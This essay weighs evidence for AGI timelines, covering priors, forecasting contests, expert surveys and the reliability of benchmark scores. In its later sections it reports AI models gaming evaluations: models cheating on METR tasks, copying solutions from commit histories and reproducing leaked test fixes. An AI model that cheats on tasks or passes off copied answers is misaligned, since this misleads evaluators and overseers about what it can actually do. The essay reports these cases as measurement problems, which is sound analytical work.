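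Davidson notes that an outside-view prior isn't much use when there is a good measure of progress. For example, to forecast when chips will hold a given number of transistors, one would extend the trend in transistors per chip. The equivalent for AGI would be a measure that starts at nothing, ends at AGI and rises steadily in between.

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that his own old area of AI, the use of probability, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability over the previous twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years, he asked other researchers with about twenty years in their fields for the same estimate. He told them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, since with hindsight one can always define an area in which progress has been great. The same rule would help anyone choosing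 stages.

The answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) varied widely. Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at about 1%, Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning at 5%, and Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%. In constraint satisfaction, where a program looks for a solution that obeys a set of rules, Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz said programs had reached human level twenty years before.

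If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 380 remain. If it covers 10% in that time, 180 years remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and perhaps many centuries.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this arithmetic to Hanson's sample and to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. It assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

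| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The results differ by a factor of more than ten, depending on who answers. Part of the reason is that respondents differ in experience. If progress has sped up, those who joined the field recently have seen only the fast years, and two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

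The sample matters too. In a review of expert surveys, Open Philanthropy complained that the participants in one were "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that researchers asked directly for a date usually said thirty or forty years, far sooner than Hanson's fractions implied. Among other explanations, she suggested that Hanson had reached slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress, that people are overoptimistic when they name a date directly, and that a few fast subfields might produce human-level AI without the rest. The larger 2016 survey included both kinds of question. Extrapolating the fractions gave a median of 36 years from 2020, and so did one of the direct questions, which suggests that whom Hanson asked explains at least some of the gap.

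But even with a better sample, the arithmetic would still assume that progress continues at a constant rate. Suppose a company is laying a cable network and doubles its total length every year. After ten years it has laid an eighth of what it needs. Hanson's method would predict another 70 years, but the company will finish in three.

Several of Hanson's respondents saw steady progress over decades in which computing became vastly cheaper, so extending that progress for 372 years assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper throughout. Davidson assumed that the price would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. At that pace, computing would end up about 10⁴⁶ times cheaper, which nobody should expect. Anyone who accepts the 5% figure must therefore think either that progress will stall long before AGI or that later increases in computing power will bring more progress toward AGI than earlier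 ones did.

Progress since the survey favours the latter. In 2012 Mitchell estimated 5% progress in twenty years for analogical reasoning, which implies 380 more years. By 2026 several models had scored 98.5% on the rule-finding puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. One test doesn't cover a whole subfield, and ARC Prize has since had to write harder ones. Still, at Mitchell's rate, models should have scored far lower.

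Users of the insights-based model guess what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, so researchers don't have to estimate a percentage of ability. If discoveries come at a steady rate from 1945 on, and researchers made half of the necessary ones in the 81 years to 2026, the rest will take another 81 years. The rest will take about 20 years if researchers have made 80%, and nine if they have made 90%. So the chance of AGI by 2036 is the user's probability that researchers have already made at least 89% of the discoveries.

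According to Epoch AI, users can enter their own distribution for this fraction or choose a Pareto distribution, a curve with a very long tail. This choice determines whether progress affects the forecast. With the simplest Pareto distribution, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(81 + 10), or 11%, and, as with the lottery, it depends only on how long research has gone on without success. (Davidson points out that Pareto distributions are a special case of the semi-informative framework.) Users who want GPT-6 Astra to affect the forecast have to raise the fraction themselves, and the model includes no guidance on how far.

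### The objection that the tasks were easy

When a computer does something people thought required intelligence, they often conclude that the task didn't require much intelligence after all. If they are right, we learn about the task and not about AGI. The result would have been just as likely if AGI were a century away as if it were near, so its Bayes factor is about 1.

A sceptic in the published debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* gives a reason to think so. Children mostly form the concept of a chair by themselves, rather than copying it from other people, and then learn that the word "chair" goes with it. The sceptic argues that language models and image generators don't form ideas in this way, and that the question of AGI is about the ability to do so. If so, a machine could pass any number of exams without coming closer to AGI.

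The objection is stronger than it may look. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain mathematics test is easy, meaning that systems far short of AGI could pass it. If the test is easy, there is a 90% chance that a model passes it by 2026, whether AGI is near or far. If it isn't easy, that chance is 90% if AGI is near and 5% if AGI is far.

Suppose a model passes. It had a 90% chance of passing if AGI is near and a 47.5% chance if AGI is far, which is the average of 90% for an easy test and 5% for a hard one. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.9, which raises a 2.6% chance of AGI to only 4.9%, while the forecaster's probability that the test was easy rises from 50% to 93%. So the sceptic is right that we learn mostly about the test from a single pass. In general, someone who thinks a test has a 50% chance of being easy can never get a factor above 2 from it, however impressive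 the result.

But a factor of 1.9 is still some evidence, and models have passed more than one test. If they pass five such tests, and whether one is easy has no bearing on the others, the factors multiply to about 24. If the tests are instead either all easy or all hard, because a single trick solves them all, five passes are barely stronger evidence than one, and the combined factor is about 2.

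The disagreement is therefore about whether the tasks that AI has mastered share something that makes them easy. The sceptic in the debate thinks they do, since none of them would require a machine to form ideas by itself. One can test this claim with tasks chosen to exclude the suspected trick. If the trick is recalling training material, ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, is a better test than a bar exam. The best score on it more than doubled between July and November 2026. The sceptic can reply that working out a small game is still far from forming a new concept, but should then say which task would *not* turn out to be easy.

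A forecaster who takes the factor for success to be 1 must also accept that failure would not have changed the odds of AGI being near. In the example with one test, however, a failure would have lowered those odds by a factor of about five. Many sceptics would have taken a lack of progress since 2020 as a sign that AGI is far off, so they can't consistently treat the progress that did happen as irrelevant.

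The definition of AGI also weakens the objection, because AGI has to do virtually *any* cognitive task, including those that turn out to be easy. Davidson's model with independent goals is the objection in its purest form, since success at one goal is no evidence about the difficulty of the others. Yet in Davidson's table, going from three remaining goals to one raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.8% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by about 30. To keep the factor near 1, the sceptic has to hold that the number of remaining goals hasn't fallen, because nothing AI has mastered was one of the goals that matter.

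Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* describes how that could happen. As AI systems succeeded at image recognition, essay writing and the bar exam, people discovered how much else human-level AI involves, so the goal moved away almost as fast as AI approached it. Self-driving cars had earlier made rapid progress before the goal turned out to be further away than it had seemed. In the model with a shared rate, this is like completing the fourth of five stages and then learning that there are seven. Learning this cuts the chance of AGI within ten years from 41% to 2.6%.

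Such discoveries are a good reason to assume more stages from the beginning. But a forecaster who has already allowed for them shouldn't lower their estimate again when the next one comes, because they expected it.

### Other evidence that should move Davidson's prior

Davidson begins the appendix on further evidence by noting that, in 2021, no AI system came close to a human at running a company, writing a novel, doing scientific research or being a good parent. Davidson thought this should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. How much lower depends on the size of the gap, how fast AI is improving, how steady that improvement will be and how confident the forecaster is about all this.

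A forecaster in 2026 has to judge each of these again. Davidson included such evidence by counting a few future years as failures in advance, which lowered the estimate from 8% to 4.6%. This method can only lower the estimate, and Davidson suggested no equally simple adjustment for systems that turn out to be better than expected.

Two other items in the appendix, expert surveys and Cotra's biological anchors, suggest a higher probability of AGI, but a reader who updates towards either risks counting the same progress twice. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's later model and Epoch AI's GATE both use Cotra's method to estimate the computing power that AGI needs, then add the speed-up from AI systems that do AI research. Because all three models share Cotra's estimate of computing power, their agreement only weakly supports it.

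Economic evidence points both ways. Many economic models imply that growth would accelerate if machines could replace human workers. Income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which may be a reason to doubt that such a change is coming. But several models of the world economy over the very long run predict much faster growth this century. The American record seems to be the weaker evidence, with a Bayes factor close to 1, because growth would probably have been steady up to now whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred.

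Even the person isolated since 1956 could hear about one sign of progress that Davidson mentions elsewhere in the report, the 21% annual growth in attendance at the largest AI conferences between 2011 and 2018. People tend to join a field when it is going well, so a sudden influx of researchers suggests that earlier research succeeded. In Davidson's model, the newcomers only add trials, and the reason they came doesn't affect the forecast. The isolated person could reasonably raise their estimate on hearing about them, but only a little, since researchers also follow money and fashion.

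## Measuring how surprising the progress was

Few people in 2026 can reliably remember what they expected of AI in 2021. But several groups of forecasters recorded predictions of how well AI systems would do on particular tests by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed.

To calculate a Bayes factor, we need at least two views that assigned different probabilities to the same result beforehand, so a low probability in one of these records is not enough on its own.

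### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be in June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best score on it at the time was 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

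*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. Forecasters had predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH, but the actual best was 50.3%. They had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the actual best was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slightly faster than predicted on a video benchmark and slightly slower on a test of resistance to doctored images.

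The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly optimistic.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain some of the miss. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit alone had pushed the MMLU result outside his range. He was 90% sure that he would have been badly wrong on MATH even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no limit on its width. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in *2026*.

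One of Steinhardt's readers suggested a base rate that might have helped. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Someone who had looked up a few such cases would have given a jump on MATH more than a negligible chance.

Luck also contributed to the size of the miss. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, and its developers published the result on the day the questions closed.

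Steinhardt then registered forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. So someone who had already updated on Minerva had little reason to update again after the second year.

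### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between experts in relevant fields and *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

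| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Multiplying all four gives about 65. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then be 98% confident in the experts.

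Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, but this is correct only if the results are independent. It's hard to believe that many superforecasters would have bet at those odds. The same kind of language model produced the high scores on all three written tests, so a superforecaster who heard about the MATH score early would surely have raised their forecast for MMLU.

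At the other extreme, we can treat the four results as a single event. The experts gave them an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, so the results favour the experts by a factor of about 2.5. If we had trusted the two groups equally beforehand, we would now put 72% of our trust in the experts.

The right figure is between 2.5 and 65, and probably much closer to 2.5. Counting the three written tests as one event and the olympiad as independent evidence gives about 9. Even that is probably too high, because strong MATH scores made an olympiad gold more likely under any view.

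Part of the experts' lead may also come from having heard about Minerva in time, as Steinhardt suggests. Minerva had reached 50% on MATH in the summer of 2022, yet the superforecasters' first-round 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%. A high factor also wouldn't mean the experts were right. They gave these results a one-in-four chance on average, so a forecaster who had given each result 50% would beat the experts by a factor of two.

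The climate questions are a reason not to trust experts on every subject. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have scored well on AI and badly on these questions. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

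Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Trend extrapolation would have been little use for forecasting MATH scores in 2021, when hardly anyone had tested a model on the benchmark.

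### The olympiad forecasts

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI would reach gold standard at the olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. The gold in 2025 therefore favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two. If no AI had reached gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or 1.1.

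Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* is unusually useful because it also states in advance what an AI winning gold would imply about timelines. Christiano wrote that it might raise the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. This would again double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3.

For that to be consistent, Christiano must have given gold a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't, for a weighted average of 8%. The result was a considerable surprise on both assumptions, so it only doubled the odds of transformative AI by 2040.

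Christiano also cautioned that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. An early version of the post said that Yudkowsky should get twice as much weight as Christiano if Yudkowsky won. Christiano moved this to a footnote after a reader objected, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question for long.

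How a system won also matters. OpenAI used an experimental language model that worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who says the method was not specific to the task. Several readers had expected that a program built for the purpose could reach gold in a lucky year by grinding through geometry and other mechanical problems, which would have been weak evidence about general ability.

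However, the model did not solve problem six, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number six, and had said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving it.

By July 2025, a gold was also much less surprising than it had been in 2021. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written shortly before the competition, warned that the baseline was already high and that some results would generate hype without being very informative. A forecaster who had updated on each earlier advance in mathematics should have updated by less than Christiano's factor of two on the day of the announcement.

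### Forecasts made since 2025

Later forecasters had seen the earlier misses, and some did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts from 421 people. AI Digest, which organised the survey, recruited them mainly on X and through its monthly newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

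| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
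| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

FrontierMath scores rose twentyfold in a year, but this didn't surprise the survey respondents, whose median prediction was almost exactly right. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the starting figure in the survey was outdated.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, predicted even faster progress. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion.

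These grades depend on some awkward choices, such as which forecast to use as the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds four times in five, grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the project had published with an error. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the overall estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

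The same progress was faster than superforecasters predicted in 2022 but slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Someone who had believed that scenario should have moved their AGI date later after seeing the results for 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts on some of the panel's near-term questions, along with other forecasts from the previous 18 months. Todd sat on the panel and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

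| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
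| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of these are central estimates, so they don't provide the probabilities that a Bayes factor requires. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Still, the direction is consistent, and it holds even for Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the 2025 survey. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that Cotra's January forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 already looked too low in early March.

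The forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed it, and doing so could take years, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of lesser open problems by October.

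Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

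Suppose someone in August 2021 expected AGI in 30 years and a MATH score of 50% in nearly four. AI reached that score in ten months. They could conclude that AI is three years ahead of schedule and expect AGI in 27 years. Or they could conclude that AI is moving more than four times as fast as they thought, and expect it in six or seven. The MATH forecast isn't enough to choose between these conclusions, because it doesn't cover how MATH scores relate to AGI.

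Later progress supports the smaller correction. The MATH score rose by 43 points in ten months, then by about 19 points in the following year. The comparison is rough because scores can't exceed 100%, but the earlier rise looks more like a jump than a lasting fourfold increase in speed.

Rescaling the dates in *AI 2027* is reasonable because the scenario connects benchmarks and revenue to AGI. At 0.65 of the predicted pace, the rapid progress it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Davidson's prior has no such path to AGI, so a forecaster can't rescale it in the same way.

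Some people also expect AGI late for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades and disagrees with Lifland mainly about how much benchmarks matter. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and may have been slightly less accurate. The 2025 results therefore have a Bayes factor of about 1 as evidence between the two groups.

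The 2022 tournament has the same difficulty. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that its participants agreed much more about near-term AI results than about AI risk, and near-term results can't do much to settle a disagreement between people who predicted the same results. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. This is only weak evidence that short-run accuracy is irrelevant, because 38 questions are few and views on extinction aren't the same as views on AGI dates. But nobody has shown that short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the use of track records for long-horizon questions an open problem.

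Trusting the more accurate group also limits how high a forecast can go. On the tournament's question about AGI by 2030, superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%, so a forecaster who weighs only these two views can't go above 9%, even with a factor of 65 in the experts' favour. To go higher, the forecaster needs a third view that predicted the progress better than the experts did.

How much a missed forecast should change someone's AGI date also depends on why it missed. Todd blames some of his own low forecasts on overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. That mistake is about how benchmark scores rise, so someone who made it should correct their benchmark forecasts without moving their AGI date much. Todd's other explanation is more relevant to AGI. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024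 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so anyone whose AGI date depended on a return to the slower one should revise it.

Christiano's factor of two is a reasonable guide to how much to update on one striking result. Doubling the calendar-year model's 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 gives about 5%. This is only approximate, because Christiano's factor was for transformative AI by 2040.

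The mathematical research probably deserves more weight than any benchmark score. Many people, including Todd, expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics, so forecasters who expected AGI to be far off because of it have lost one of their reasons. They can still argue that proofs are easier to check than most work, and that the gap may be much wider in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

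## Correcting for selection in the capability evidence

Christiano could give a Bayes factor for an olympiad gold because he had named the contest in advance, and everyone would hear the result whether or not an AI won. But most news about AI is *filtered* evidence, which GreaterWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. For example, a company announces the test on which its model set a record and leaves out the tests on which the model did badly.

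Using filtered evidence correctly means updating on the fact that the result reached you, not only on the result. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

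| How the speaker chose | Bayes factor for a heads-biased coin | Probability that it is heads-biased |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before looking | 8 | 89% |
| Looked for any three heads to report | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head | 1/16 | 6% |

In the second row, the speaker needs only three heads out of ten flips. A heads-biased coin gives at least three heads 99.7% of the time and a tails-biased coin 70% of the time, so the report is only weak evidence about which coin was flipped. In the third row, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails.

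Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. In the second row the factor shrinks a lot, but it stays above 1.

A favourable report can count against a claim. If a car dealer's best argument for a car is that the ashtray is clean, the buyer should think less of the car. Gwern, in *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, models arguments as random draws from a distribution and shows that responding this way can be rational when some draws go unreported.

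### Tests that models were about to pass

Researchers rarely publish a benchmark that models already pass. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, filtered its questions against the best language models of the day.

Building a test from questions a model got wrong can create apparent progress by itself. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the designer keeps the 500 or so that it got wrong. The model's initial score on the new test is 0%, but it scores about 50% if it tries again. Real models are less random, so the effect is smaller, but the first gains on such a test are still partly luck.

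Designers also avoid tests that are far too hard, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero for ten years is useless. So at any time, most popular benchmarks are ones on which scores are about to rise, and a forecaster should expect steep curves even if AGI is a long way off. How long models take to master a test, and how much harder its replacement is, are better evidence than the steepness of one curve.

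A good benchmark also needs answers that are quick to mark, preferably by computer, and so does reinforcement learning. Models therefore get the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to test, and we should expect their scores on those tasks to be ahead of their other abilities. Marcus similarly thinks, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that Claude Mythos's methods probably work best in coding and mathematics, where formal verification applies.

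*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR tried to widen its tests in November 2026. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the staff considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, some of the capabilities METR measures kept improving exponentially.

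Benchmarks also tend to start each problem afresh, whereas an employee learns from last month's mistakes. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them "5/10" at these short tasks and blamed their inability to learn on the job. Ryan Greenblatt replied that simple extra training would probably make models good at Patel's podcasting tasks, and that in software engineering something other than learning usually holds them back. Models have improved since June 2025, but a test made of separate problems still couldn't show whether the inability to learn on the job is what limits them.

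AGI also has to do the tasks that nobody can grade quickly. A forecaster can therefore treat a coding score as strong evidence about coding ability and still need separate evidence about judgment.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed.

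If those 82 problems are impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the whole benchmark. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Models were running out of problems they could solve fairly, which made progress look slower.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so their training data evidently included some of the test.

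OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. The audit was therefore well suited to finding tests that reject correct answers, but it may have missed tests that raise scores by accepting wrong ones.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which would cap a fair score at 76–85%.

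A score of 80.3% is suspiciously close to that limit. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

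Broken tasks alone can't explain a rise of 57 points, because the same tasks were broken when the best score was 23.3%. Leaks and copying could explain part of the rise, since newer models may have seen more of the answers and may be better at finding them. The forecaster should trust gains in the middle of the range more than those near the top.

Mathematics tests have errors too, and Epoch AI has had to correct FrontierMath. A forecaster who compares scores from before and after such a correction may be comparing two different tests.

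### One model with several scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Both scores are correct, but the higher one is better evidence of what the model can do with software suited to it, and the lower one is better for comparing models. With the Standard harness, the best score rose by 16 points between September and November, from Astra's 62.7% to Claude Fable 5.2's 79%. Comparing Fable's 79% with Astra's 99.9% would make it look as though AI had got worse.

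Cheating causes a similar problem. METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depends on how the evaluator counts the model's cheating. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails the other 25. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the evaluator drops those 15 tasks, and 75% if cheating counts as success.

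For AGI forecasts, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't done the work an employer would want. Forecasters should apply the same rule to every model, whichever rule they choose. If newer models cheat more often, changing the rule between models could look like progress or hide it.

### What developers choose to publish

In late 2026 OpenAI began publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text before the later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If OpenAI had started publishing it at the end of 2025, readers might have concluded that progress had stopped. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and reasoning models,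 which perplexity doesn't cover.

The timing is a reason to discount the recent rise a little. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. However, publishing gave competitors useful information, so OpenAI gave up more than it would have with an ordinary announcement.

Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and that AI-assisted research probably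 accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers. If so, what is missing probably includes more signs of progress than signs of trouble. But METR found that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which is right.

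Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. This is partly right, since anyone who had fully believed Anthropic had little reason to update on the assessment. But forecasters who had discounted Anthropic's claims because the company selected them could reasonably remove some of that discount once METR had looked at the evidence.

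### Naam's comparison with real work

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared benchmark horizons with records of AI agents at work inside OpenAI and Google. These companies had published how often agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Naam estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

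For the benchmark side, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% time horizons, counting every five points as a doubling. This gave roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its own figure, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its own figure.

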